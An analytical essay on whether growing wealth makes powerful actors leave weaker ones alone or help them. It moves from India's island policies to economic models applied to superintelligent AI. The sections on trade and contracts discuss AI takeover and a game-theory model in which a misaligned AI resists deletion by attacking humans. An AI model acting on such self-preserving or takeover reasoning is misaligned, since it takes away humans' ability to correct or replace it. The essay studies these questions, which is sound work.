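# Whether the Powerful Find It Easier to Leave Others Alone, or to Help Them, as They Advance

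## The question and the terms it needs

As a person, a state or a machine grows richer and more capable, it can leave weaker parties alone, or help them, at a smaller sacrifice. It can also take from them more easily and at less risk. People have long asked whether progress, on balance, makes empires gentler toward weaker neighbours, and researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same about machines and their makers. The answers depend on a few distinctions and some simple arithmetic, which are easier to see in a small case.

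North Sentinel Island, about 60 square kilometres of land in the Bay of Bengal, belongs to India. The Sentinelese, who hunt and gather there, want no visitors. NDTV reported that an Indian minister told parliament that they number about 50 and that the government follows an "eyes-on and hands-off" practice toward them. India could easily occupy the island, but it keeps away. M. Sasikumar, deputy director of the Anthropological Survey of India, told The Hindu that the authorities gave up all contact expeditions after 1996, while police, coast guard and navy patrols stop poachers from landing. In November 2018 an American, John Allen Chau, went ashore anyway, and the islanders allegedly killed him. Sasikumar said the killing was a reason to warn the fishermen who ferry such visitors across and to strengthen the security forces.

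The same government plans to build a port, airport, township and power plant on Great Nicobar, an island in the same territory. About 300 Shompen, another people whom India classes as particularly vulnerable, live in its forests. According to Outlook India's *Rahul Gandhi On Great Nicobar*, the project will cost 92,000 crore rupees (920 billion) and may raise the island's population from 8,000 to 350,000. Saha, in *Will not stop Great Nicobar port, work will start by 2028*, quotes the shipping minister, Sarbananda Sonowal, on the opposition to the port: "This will not stop." About three quarters of India's transhipment cargo, the containers that change ships on the way, goes through foreign ports. Great Nicobar lies near the Strait of Malacca, a major trade route. The governing party has also promoted the project as a "strategic gateway to crush China", according to NEPM's *It's one of the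 world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers* (2026).

India stays off North Sentinel Island but builds on Great Nicobar, so its wealth cannot explain the difference. The obvious possible explanation is that Great Nicobar has a site for a port, but the two cases differ in other ways too. The Sentinelese drive off people who land, while the Shompen of Great Nicobar are not hostile, and mainland Indians have lived on their island for decades.

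The same question can be asked with a ruling group in India's place and its own public in the islanders'. Rulers have usually had to leave the public a good deal, because they needed its taxes, labour and obedience. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime last without wide support, and that its members could then take a larger share of what the country produces. The question can also be asked with humanity in the islanders' place and a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work, in India's. Humans would still hold land, sunlight and materials that such a system could use.

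In each version, one party could impose its will on the other without sacrificing more than it was willing to. Here that party is the strong actor and the other is the weak actor. The versions are alike only up to a point. Indian voters can imagine being Sentinelese, and a ruler has relatives among the public, but an AI system might not have any comparable fellow feeling, especially if it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended.

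### Harming, leaving alone and helping

A strong actor leaves a weak one alone when it could take the weak actor's resources or direct how it lives, but does neither. A kingdom without boats does not leave an island alone in this sense, because it has no choice.

Leaving people alone also costs money. India pays for the patrols around North Sentinel, and a patrol that turns back poachers is already partly helping. After a forest fire there in 2014, the administration had the means to intervene and checked whether it had a reason to, sending a survey aircraft over the island and then a boat around it. Sasikumar, who was on both trips, saw 16 apparently healthy people on the shore, and nobody landed.

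Helping means spending resources on the weak actor's ends, as the weak actor sees them. Without that last condition, almost any conquest could be called help. Sonowal says that the people of Great Nicobar are keenly awaiting the airport and the port. Manish Chandi, a researcher who has worked among the indigenous peoples of these islands, told Outlook India that none of the Shompen families he had met wanted outsiders to settle or build there. Both men may be right, because settlers, Nicobarese and Shompen share the island and need not want the same thing. The port could help some of them and harm others. If the state built a school over Shompen objections, that would count as directing how they live, even if officials meant it kindly.

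Harm is the remaining case, in which the strong actor takes what the weak one has, or runs its life, to the weak one's loss. It does not require ill will. The environment minister, Bhupendra Yadav, insists that the Great Nicobar project poses no threat to the tribal groups. If he is sincere but wrong, the Shompen would still lose their forest as a side effect of a shipping plan. Much of the worry about powerful AI is likewise about systems that are indifferent to humans rather than hostile.

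Being left alone today is also different from being safe from interference tomorrow. Political philosophers call that safety non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere, even power they don't use. India shows restraint toward the Sentinelese, but a change of policy could end it.

### Costs, gains and concern

Progress can change a strong actor's ability, incentive and concern. Ability is what the actor has the means to do. Incentive is what it gains for itself by restraint or help, such as trade, a good reputation, or avoiding a fight. Concern is how much it cares what happens to the weak actor, apart from any benefit to itself. People often confuse these, for example by assuming that a rich country will be generous because it can afford to be.

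A simple piece of accounting keeps them apart. Let *G* be what the strong actor would gain by interfering, and *C* what interfering would cost it, counting soldiers, money, lost trade and disgrace. Let *H* be the harm to the weak actor, and *k* the weight that the strong actor gives to a unit of the weak actor's welfare against a unit of its own. An indifferent actor has a *k* of zero. A hostile one has a *k* below zero and counts the harm as a gain. The strong actor leaves the weak one alone when

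*C* + *kH* > *G*

For help, let *B* be the benefit to the weak actor, *R* whatever comes back to the helper, and *X* the price. The strong actor helps when

*kB* + *R* > *X*

Suppose, for example, that interfering would gain a strong actor 100, cost it 60 and do 1,000 of harm to a weak one. If the strong actor weighs the weak one's welfare at a twentieth of its own, the harm counts for 50. The total of 110 exceeds the gain, so it stays away. An indifferent actor would count only the 60 and interfere. If better ships and drones then cut the cost to 30, the concerned actor's total falls to 80 and it interferes too, though its concern has not changed. If a cheap substitute later reduces the gain to 70, it withdraws.

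Progress affects each of these terms, sometimes in both directions. India's growth has increased the gain from interfering, because Galathea Bay, where the port is to stand, would be worth little to a country without container ships and a rival at sea. But growth has also given India the money to keep paying foreign ports for the same service. The cost of interfering falls as transport and surveillance improve, and rises when a politician can walk through a condemned forest with a camera, as the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi did on Great Nicobar. A richer state can do more harm, since a poor one could not bring 350,000 people to the island, but it can also vaccinate and compensate. The effect on concern is the hardest to predict, because prosperous people may take more interest in distant strangers, or may need them less and forget them.

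The accounting makes an important simplification by treating the strong actor as a single mind with a single *k*, but India has a shipping minister, an opposition, courts, and anthropologists who draft policies for the Sentinelese. A state's concern results from argument among such people, and it can change with an election.

A second difficulty is that an observer sees that the strong actor kept away but not why. India's restraint toward North Sentinel fits a high *k*, but it fits equally well with the island having nothing India wants and inhabitants who make landing unpleasant. These explanations would predict different behaviour only once somebody found a use for the island. Any historical example of a gentle great power raises the same doubt.

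### What more wealth is worth

The letters above stand for value to the strong actor, and different actors get different amounts of value from the same amount of money. Economists describe how money turns into value with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of resources. Most of the debate concerns three shapes of this function.

Under linear utility, each extra unit is worth as much as the last. For example, someone with linear utility in years of bliss would find 2,000 years exactly twice as good as 1,000. This example shows that someone with linear utility can be entirely selfish. It comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI.

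Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of resources is worth the same. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how abundance might reduce conflict, the technologist Eric Drexler gives the example that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Under linear utility, the larger step would be worth a thousand times as much.

A bounded utility function has an upper limit. For example, if *W* units of resources give an actor a utility of *W*/(*W* + 1), one unit achieves 50% of the limit, nine units achieve 90%, and 99 units achieve 99%. The next 900 units add less than one percentage point. A goal like this is resource-satiable if a small part of the available resources is enough to meet it almost completely. Whether a goal qualifies depends partly on the amount of resources available. The goal of a decent income for everybody on Earth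 would be satiable in a rich enough world, while a wish to own as many galaxies as possible would never be.

Real people fit none of these curves exactly. Drexler concedes that someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about receiving $200 million a year instead of $100 million, although both gains have the same value on a logarithmic curve. How much a gain seems to be worth depends on what a person already has when choosing. People also have several wants, each with a different curve, so a billionaire may have more than enough houses but still want much more influence.

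The shape of an actor's utility function determines how growth changes the utility lost by helping. Suppose helping costs $1 billion. An actor with logarithmic utility loses about 0.01 units of utility if it has $100 billion, and about 0.0001, a hundred times less, if it has $10 trillion. An actor with linear utility loses the same amount at either level of wealth.

The actor in the earlier example stood to gain 100 by interfering, at a cost of 60, with 50 for the harm. If it has logarithmic utility and becomes ten times richer while the sums of money at stake stay the same, the gain shrinks to about 10 and the cost to about 6. The 50 does not shrink, as long as the actor cares about the weak party's fate in itself and not about the money involved. The cost and the harm now total 56 against a gain of 10, where before they totaled 110 against 100, so restraint has become much easier. An indifferent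 actor compares a cost of 6 with a gain of 10 and still interferes, because growth has shrunk both numbers in the same proportion.

That result depends on the sums involved staying the same, but a richer actor may well find bigger uses for the weak one's land. It also depends on the richer actor's concern for the weak one not fading.

### Wealth and share

All of these functions measure what an actor has in absolute terms, but people also care about their share of the total. Suppose a strong party holds 60 units and a weak one holds 40. The total then grows a hundredfold, leaving the strong party with 9,900 units and the weak one with 100. The weak party has 2.5 times as much as before, but its share has dropped from 40% to 1%. It can get more food and medicine, but it has probably lost its say in what happens next, because bargaining power and military strength depend mostly on ratios.

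The same thing could happen with population on Great Nicobar. The Shompen are now about one in 27 of the island's inhabitants. If the projections hold, they will be fewer than one in a thousand, even if no Shompen die or move away.

In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The hundredfold expansion above is a Pareto improvement if measured by wealth, but a loss for the weak party if measured by share. Some disputes about whether abundance is good for the weak depend on which measure the speaker has in mind. Others are about power concentration, in which a few people or systems hold nearly unchecked control over everyone else, and which can happen while everybody gets richer.

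### Who holds which view

Drexler states the hopeful view most clearly in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk he later developed into an essay of the same name. He argues that if resources grew a thousandfold, fighting over them would make little sense. Bostrom and colleagues make the related point that in a rich enough world, it would matter less how much the strong cared about others, as long as they cared a little. The thing to prevent would be their not caring at all.

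Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects zero from superintelligent machines built the way companies now build AI. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he argues that such a machine would not give up even a trivial amount of sunlight for people it did not care about. Forethought's position lies between these. In its essay, it accepts that richer people will probably spend a larger share of their resources on altruistic ends, but doubts that they will spend most of their resources that way.

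## The argument that abundance makes generosity cheap

Drexler (2018) starts with two parties, A and B, which may be people, firms or states. They divide one unit of resources, so whatever A gains, B loses. If each holds half and A then takes 90%, A has not quite doubled its holding, while B has lost four fifths of its own. On a logarithmic scale B's loss is much bigger than A's gain, but that gives A no reason to hold back unless A cares about B.

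If the total grows by half, an even split raises each party's holding from 0.5 units to 0.75. If A instead takes 90% of the new total, it has 1.35 units, 2.7 times its original holding, and B falls to 0.15. A's logarithmic utility, measured in doublings, rises by about 0.6 with the even split and about 1.4 with the 90% share. Drexler concludes that growth on this scale leaves plenty of reason to be greedy. Growing by half takes about twelve years at the world economy's usual 3.5% a year.

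With a thousandfold expansion, an even split gives A 500 units, or ten doublings, while taking 90% gives it 900 units, or 10.8 doublings. Sharing equally therefore gives A more than nine tenths of the value it would get by taking 90%. Even if A takes 90%, B ends up with 100 units, 200 times what it started with. A would now have to keep the entire gain to leave B no better off.

At 3.5% annual growth, a thousandfold expansion would take two centuries, and hardly anyone bargains over wealth that far off. Drexler expects AI to make it happen much sooner, because systems that automate research would speed up the invention of better systems and of cheaper ways to make almost everything.

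The comparison so far leaves out resistance from B and everyone else. If A tried to take 90%, they would fight back, and the fight could destroy far more than A hoped to win. Drexler argues that, given this risk, A would lose on average by trying and does best to aim for a division the others see as reasonably fair.

The 2024 essay version, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that people can satisfy some wants completely, after which extra resources stop mattering, and that a growing part of what people value would be information, such as designs, software or music, which one person can use without leaving less for others. Economists call such goods non-rival.

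This affects behaviour only if decision-makers expect the expansion before it arrives. Drexler complained in 2018 that there was no overlap between the technologies officials found credible and those he thought physics and engineering allowed. A government that expects ordinary growth will keep preparing to fight over resources in the South China Sea. Drexler wanted people to work out plans and draft agreements informally, so that officials could use them once AI had visibly changed the outlook.

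### Status and power over others

Drexler concedes that abundance cannot satisfy every want, because people care about rank and only one person can be first. He answers that growth can end poverty without changing the ranking. In the talk he imagines billionaires who stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people in the world have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy a billionaire who wants to stay ahead, but not one who wants the gap to grow.

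Power over other people is a harder case for this argument, and Drexler admits that the value people place on it "remains problematic". However much production grows, A and B cannot both rule each other. A ruler who enjoys command itself, apart from the goods it brings, loses something when the subjects start to run their own lives, and greater wealth does not make up for it. Drexler treats the problem mostly as one of security, which he believes defensive technology could solve. He says people object to others' wealth because the owners tend to use it at other people's expense.

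He also grants that resources are only one cause of war. Religion, ethnicity and grievance have become causes in their own right, and he thinks the effects of old struggles over land would persist even if the struggles ended.

### A little concern in a very rich world

Drexler asks what self-interested parties would do, while Bostrom and colleagues ask what people with many different values should want if superintelligence might be coming, and look for conclusions that hold whatever a person's politics. For example, people who care a lot about equality and people who care little might both have reason to give it more weight than they do now, even if they never agree on how much.

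One such reason is risk. If superintelligence could kill everyone, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI bears part of the danger, so fairness would entitle her to part of the benefit. Another is that nobody knows who will build it. Most people gain less from each extra unit of wealth as they get richer, so they would benefit from agreeing beforehand that the winners will share, much as homeowners buy fire insurance. Bostrom and colleagues extend this reasoning to power, suggesting that most people would rather be certain of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten lives and a 90% chance of running none.

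The insurance argument weakens as the winner becomes easier to predict. A country or company that believes it is far ahead has little reason to insure itself against losing. Growth alone might not spread the gains, because income from capital is more unequal than income from wages. If machines replaced most workers, the owners of the machines would receive a larger share of total income.

Bostrom and colleagues estimate that paying everyone alive $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion, several times what the world produced in 2017. For that to be only 5% of world output, the economy would have to grow 50 to 75 times, to about $6 quadrillion, which takes roughly six doublings. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take some 210 years. But the economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks the economy might double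 every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives. Their calculation covers only the income, although they also picture futuristic healthcare and entertainment for everyone.

The same reasoning applies to foreign aid. When a poor state gives 0.1% of its output, the sum is too small to make much difference. An extremely rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with the same share. Whether it gave 0.1%, 1% or 10% might then matter much less than whether it gave anything.

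Their other example is a planner who cares a little about animals but mostly about consumers, who want cheap meat. She permits factory farming while the economy is small and starts to discourage it once the economy is large enough. The less she cares about animals, the later that point comes, and if she does not care at all, it never comes. If her utility from wealth is logarithmic and ending factory farming costs a fixed sum, a planner who cared a tenth as much about animals would need an economy roughly ten times as large before she acted. If her utility were linear, growth would never change her mind.

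Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. They want a vastly richer world to fulfil a wide range of resource-satiable goals, which limited resources can fully meet, if each goal has at least a little support and people object only to the resources it would use.

That proviso excludes many cases. Offering medicine to 300 Shompen costs India very little and interferes with no one's plans. But keeping Galathea Bay empty conflicts with the plan to build a port there, and more wealth resolves that conflict only if India can get the port's benefits elsewhere.

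They mention two ways to secure a floor. Many actors with different values could each keep some influence over the future, or one extremely powerful actor could be slightly generous. Relying on a single actor is riskier, because nobody else could make up for it if that actor turned out not to care about others at all. In either case, they give a reason to want the powerful to have a little concern for others, but they do not predict that the powerful will have it.

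### Rivals who both expect abundance

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to governments. The paper concerns a decade in which AI speeds up research enough to produce a century of technological progress. Over the last century, such progress raised average incomes by about 1% a year, multiplying them by about 2.7. Repeating that in a decade would be extraordinary but far short of a thousandfold increase. The larger gains in the paper come from machine labour, which might give each person thousands of AI and robot assistants.

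By default, the United States and China might sabotage each other to get a larger share of the world's resources. But if cooperation would bring the world safely to abundance, a smaller share of that abundance could be worth more than either country could expect from winning the contest. Like Drexler's argument, the paper's depends on leaders knowing what is coming. The paper also warns that a few people might capture most of the gains, and that governments might limit growth where established interests oppose it.

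The paper's other point is that richer people are more careful. Economists measure caution about money with an index of relative risk aversion. A person with logarithmic utility has an index of 1 and would be indifferent between keeping their current wealth and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it. Most people would refuse that bet, which puts their index above 1, and US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. On the paper's account, as such people get richer, they care more about avoiding a catastrophic loss relative to making an equivalent gain.

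### When fighting would still pay

Drexler does not calculate how confident a party would have to be of winning before it preferred to fight. The following example does, using figures invented here for illustration. Peace gives each side half of the total, and winning a conflict gives 90% of it. The loser gains nothing from expansion and keeps a tenth of the two sides' current combined holdings.

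The decision depends on how much winning adds, compared with peace, and how much losing takes away. Fighting breaks even when the chance of winning, *p*, is

*p* = loss / (loss + gain)

With today's total and logarithmic utility, winning adds 0.85 doublings and losing takes away 2.32. The break-even chance of winning is 2.32 / (0.85 + 2.32), or about 0.73. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

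| Total, and what the loser keeps | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's total (1 unit); loser keeps 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Total grows by half; loser keeps 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Total grows a thousandfold; loser keeps 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Total grows a thousandfold; loser keeps 100 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The prospect of a thousandfold expansion greatly raises the chance of winning that a party with logarithmic utility would need, to 94%. For a party with linear utility, the required chance rises only from 50% to 56%. Most of Drexler's effect therefore depends on the parties having diminishing returns.

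Diminishing returns favour compromise even without growth, as the 0.73 in the first row shows. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues more generally that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

Growth adds less to the argument than it first seems to. Under logarithmic utility, winning is worth 0.85 doublings more than peace whether the total is 1 unit or 1,000. The difference between half and 90% looks small only beside the ten doublings that A would get from peace anyway. Growth does increase the loss from defeat, from 2.3 doublings to 12.3, because the loser now forfeits its half of the expansion.

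In the last row, the defeated side still gets 10% of the enlarged total, or 100 units, and the break-even chance returns to 0.73, where it was before any growth. Abundance can thus make war less frightening as well as less tempting. A government that expected a generous victor, or thought the new wealth would reach everybody whoever ruled, would have less reason to avoid a fight.

With risk aversion of 1.4, the prize itself does shrink, to about a sixteenth of its earlier value for the thousandfold expansion. That is closer to Drexler's own view that a second $100 million a year would mean little to someone living on $100,000. In a footnote to his essay, he concludes from this that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which a person views it. He says his argument requires decision-makers to face what is in effect a single decision about the whole expansion, rather than a series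 of small ones.

The example supports his point. Suppose both sides keep the peace, the expansion arrives, and each has 500 units. Winning a war would then bring 900 units, and losing would leave 100, a tenth of the total. These are the figures in the first row multiplied by 1,000, so a side with logarithmic utility would fight if its chance of winning were above 0.73. The prospect of abundance is a reason to make an agreement, but a much weaker reason to keep it after the expansion, unless the agreement includes something that holds the parties to it.

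Another argument for Drexler's conclusion holds even under linear utility. If a war destroyed half of the thousandfold total, the winner's 90% would come to 450 units, less than the 500 it would have had under peace, so even a side that was certain to win would do better not to fight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this logic in its American and Chinese case. In this example, peace is better for a certain winner only if war destroys more than four ninths of the total, whether that total is small or large. Abundance therefore strengthens the argument only if the new wealth is easier to destroy than the old.

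All of this concerns parties that might lose, but a strong actor facing a weak one usually will not. If it is certain to win, it has no risk of defeat to weigh, and logarithmic utility gives it a reason to take 90% at any level of wealth. Restraint must then come from concern for the weak actor, as Bostrom and colleagues assume, and how much concern it takes depends on what the weak actor is supposed to keep. If the strong actor leaves it half of everything instead of taking it all, the strong actor gives up one doubling of wealth, whether the total is 1 unit or 1,000. If it leaves only the half unit that the weak actor has today, it also gives up one doubling now, but less than a thousandth of a doubling after a thousandfold expansion. Abundance therefore greatly reduces the sacrifice needed to let weak parties keep what they have, or to meet their basic needs, but not the sacrifice needed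 to give them an equal share.

The argument for peace between rivals therefore holds only if they have diminishing returns, fear losing the expansion if defeated, and settle the matter once, from their present positions. The argument for generosity toward the weak also requires diminishing returns, as well as some concern for the weak that does not fade as the powerful grow richer.

### Whether the powerful want things that run out

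Most people get less from their second house than from their first, but someone with a million times as much money still might not run out of uses for it. Forethought points out that as people satisfy the wants that fade quickly, they move their spending to those that fade slowly. Many hope that this will favour altruism, because a person can eat only so much but can always help one more stranger. Forethought doubts that altruism would take most of the spending, because some selfish and ideological wants fade slowly too. A person might want ever more shrines to their own image, or galaxy-sized works of art that are bigger than a rival's.

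Altruism is often linear. For someone who wants to prevent suffering, the millionth person rescued matters as much as the first. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives two theoretical reasons for valuing good outcomes linearly. First, the value of helping people here arguably should not depend on how well others are doing in distant galaxies or did in the distant past, and, given some technical assumptions, only views that are linear in the number of people meet this condition. Second, any one actor can probably affect only a tiny part of all the good in the universe, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight.

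This undermines the idea that a kind actor is safe. An actor that wanted as many flourishing people as possible could always use more land, energy and material, including what a small, unproductive community held. It might regret the community's loss and still consider it worthwhile. Concern for welfare in general might not restrain such an actor, though concern for that community in particular would.

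A worked example in the same essay shows how someone can care slightly about a shared good and still spend nothing on it. People in the example want three things: ordinary goods, simulated copies of themselves, and the existence of flourishing societies, a shared good that everybody values slightly. Ordinary goods have steeply diminishing returns, while the value of the other two rises linearly with spending. Each person values a dollar spent on copies five billion times as highly as a dollar spent on the shared good. A single ruler with $100 trillion spends $400 on ordinary goods and the rest on copies. A ruler with a thousand times as much would do the same. The ruler's concern for the shared good is above zero, as Bostrom and colleagues hoped, but another dollar spent on copies is always worth more to the ruler.

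Their case still holds if the ruler cares about a goal that can be fully met at low cost, such as nobody going hungry. The ruler might place a high value on each dollar spent preventing hunger. But then generosity depends on how much the ruler cares and how little the help costs. Beyond the first $400, more wealth doesn't change the decision.

The essay also shows how many people can fund the shared good when a single ruler would not. Suppose ten billion people split the $100 trillion equally and agree to pay for the shared good together, for example through taxes. Each dollar a person contributes then comes with ten billion dollars in total funding, which outweighs the preference for copies, so each person spends $100 on ordinary goods and $9,900 on the shared good. Without an agreement, they would spend nothing on it, since everyone would prefer that others pay. But if copies also have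 diminishing returns, a single ruler can spend more on the shared good than many uncoordinated people, because it takes less money to satisfy one person's private wants than ten billion people's.

People with linear wants may also end up holding most of the resources, however common or rare they are at the start. Forethought reasons that people with diminishing returns would avoid gambles with a large possible payoff and would trade uncertain claims on distant space for guaranteed resources near Earth, leaving the rest to people with linear wants. If that is right, an average person's attitude to money is a poor guide to the attitudes of whoever is in charge.

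Such trades can also protect modest wants. Suppose most people want a pleasant life of a familiar kind, and a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. But two groups with linear goals have much less to offer each other. If one wants the universe to worship one deity and the other wants it to worship another, no shared activity satisfies both, and they would also disagree about how to use any additional territory.

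People today often give away a fixed share of their income regardless of what it would buy, as if none of these curves applied. If that habit survived, a thousandfold rise in wealth would bring a thousandfold rise in giving, and cheaper ways to help would make each dollar go further. The weak would gain enormously in absolute terms, though the share given to them would stay the same.

The timing of an agreement may matter more than its terms. Forethought considers people with one want that is quickly satisfied and another that never is. If they bargained now, while still short of ordinary goods, many might be nearly content with a promise of plenty. Once they were very rich, they would have all the ordinary goods they wanted, so they could bargain only over the second want.

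## The argument that restraint, trade and law serve the powerful

An actor with no concern for others will still leave them alone if it would lose more than it gained by interfering. Even without armed resistance, it might lose a useful trading partner or weaken laws that protect its own property. Some economists and legal scholars think such losses could restrain even an indifferent power, including a machine.

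### Trade between unequal partners

The economist David Ricardo showed two centuries ago that a country that is better at making everything can still gain from trading with one that is worse. Yudkowsky explains why in the MIRI essay on sunlight, although he thinks Ricardo's result offers humans no protection from superintelligence. In his example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

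| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, while Sylvania could make only 1.5. Sylvania gives up less by making hot dogs, so economists say it has a comparative advantage in them. If Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both get what they wanted with less work.

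This shows that trade is better than no trade, but a strong actor can also take the weak one's land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If taking Sylvania's land would save Freedonia two hours, and conquest took almost no effort, a Freedonia that didn't care about Sylvania would gain more from conquest than from trade. Yudkowsky applies this to the European settlers in the Americas, who did not necessarily gain more from the labour of the people they met than from those people's land.

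Progress by the strong side can make this worse. Suppose Freedonia becomes 100 times as productive at both goods and Sylvania stays the same. The same exchange still saves Sylvania five hours, but it now saves Freedonia only 36 seconds. Ending the trade would hurt Sylvania as much as before, while Freedonia would lose very little. Better tools may also have made Sylvania's land more valuable.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that the weaker side can live on what it earns. A human body uses about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If a machine could do a person's daily work with one kilowatt-hour of electricity, nobody would pay the person more than the price of that electricity, which would not cover even the energy in their food. Yudkowsky's example is horses, many of which were sent to glue factories when cars arrived. Hanson (2010) is much more hopeful about machines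 in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, but he agrees that most horses could not earn enough to cover their upkeep.

One reply is that the machines' time might be too valuable to waste. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AI systems might hire humans for similar reasons long after they surpass humans at every task. The argument works as long as machine labour is scarce. But an AI system, unlike a surgeon, can copy itself if it has the chips and electricity. Once chips and electricity are the only limits, a human worker is useful only if the land and energy that keep the human alive would not produce more by running another machine.

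### Contracts between humans and machines

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, focus mostly on an earlier period, when AI systems are roughly as capable as humans and neither side can be sure of winning a fight. They ask what would happen if some of those systems were misaligned.

Under present law, a company owns its AI system and may delete it. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company will want to replace it. The system will want to prevent this, since it cannot pursue its goals after deletion, and it will expect governments to side with the company. Threats of punishment will not deter the system, because it already expects to be deleted.

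Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game in which each side can either hold back or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The second column of the table below gives their numbers, which are illustrative, so only their ranking matters.

| | Without rights for AI | With contracts, after 2,000 trades |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only the AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
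| Only the humans attack | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | 6,000 each |

Without rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking gets it 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

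Salib and Goldstein find that granting AI systems a right not to be deleted is a remedy only for some payoffs. In their version, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, leaving 3,500 for themselves. The AI obeys, because rebellion would get it only 1,000. But the scheme would fail if a one-sided attack in the original game brought the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000, because humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still have the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, because every improvement leaves less for humans.

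They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a contract like that, but a contract not to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. An attack still brings 5,000 but ends the trading, so peace becomes more profitable after 1,667 trades, when each side has earned 5,001.

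Even then, a side that expects the other to attack does better to attack too. Peace is now stable, but so is war, and which one happens depends on trust. With 1,667 trades, peace is only slightly better than attacking, so a side would have to be almost certain of the other's good faith to choose it. With 2,000 trades, it would need to think peace at least as likely as an attack, and with 3,334, a one-in-six chance of peace would be enough.

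The model also values a trade in the distant future as much as one today. If each trade were instead worth over 0.06% less than the one before it, even an endless series would be worth less than 5,000. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but in this case no number would be enough. An actor trading once a day could value next year's trades about a fifth less than this year's and still prefer peace, while one trading once a year would need almost perfect patience. A constant risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience.

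If both sides knew which trade would be the last, an attack at that point would yield 5,000, compared with 3 for not attacking. Each side would expect this and want to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace requires an open-ended number of trades. They also accept that if humans ever have nothing to offer, an AI's best strategy is again to seize what humans own. Humans could sell land and materials only until they had sold everything that an AI valued more than they did.

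Their evidence that commerce reduces violence comes from human affairs. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. These results support the model for parties that still have something to sell each other, but we can learn little from them about a party that doesn't.

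### Rules the strong need for themselves

Hanson's case for peace doesn't require humans to have useful skills. He compares people in a world of far more capable machines to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values or want their labour, but they do need them to respect property. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that people already use contracts, law and treaties to keep peace with others who look, talk and act differently. He recommends that humans and machines live intermingled, under the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible.

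A later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, explains most clearly why the strong would keep obeying these laws. Hanson wants courts to enforce retirement and bequest contracts so strictly and for so long that the practice becomes entrenched. Later generations would then hesitate to break their contracts with the old, because this might make people doubt contracts in general, on which much of the social order depends.

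Guive Assadi develops the idea in *The case for AI property rights* with the example of Alaska. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Assadi grants that people in those states care about Alaskans, but he thinks the larger reason for their restraint is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. People in every state would wonder if they were next, and would stop working and investing. If AI systems held property under the same law as humans, he argues, they would have the same reason not to rob humans, even if humans did no work at all. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he accepted a description of this future in which machines do practically all the work, while humans live off land or companies and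 buy what the machines make.

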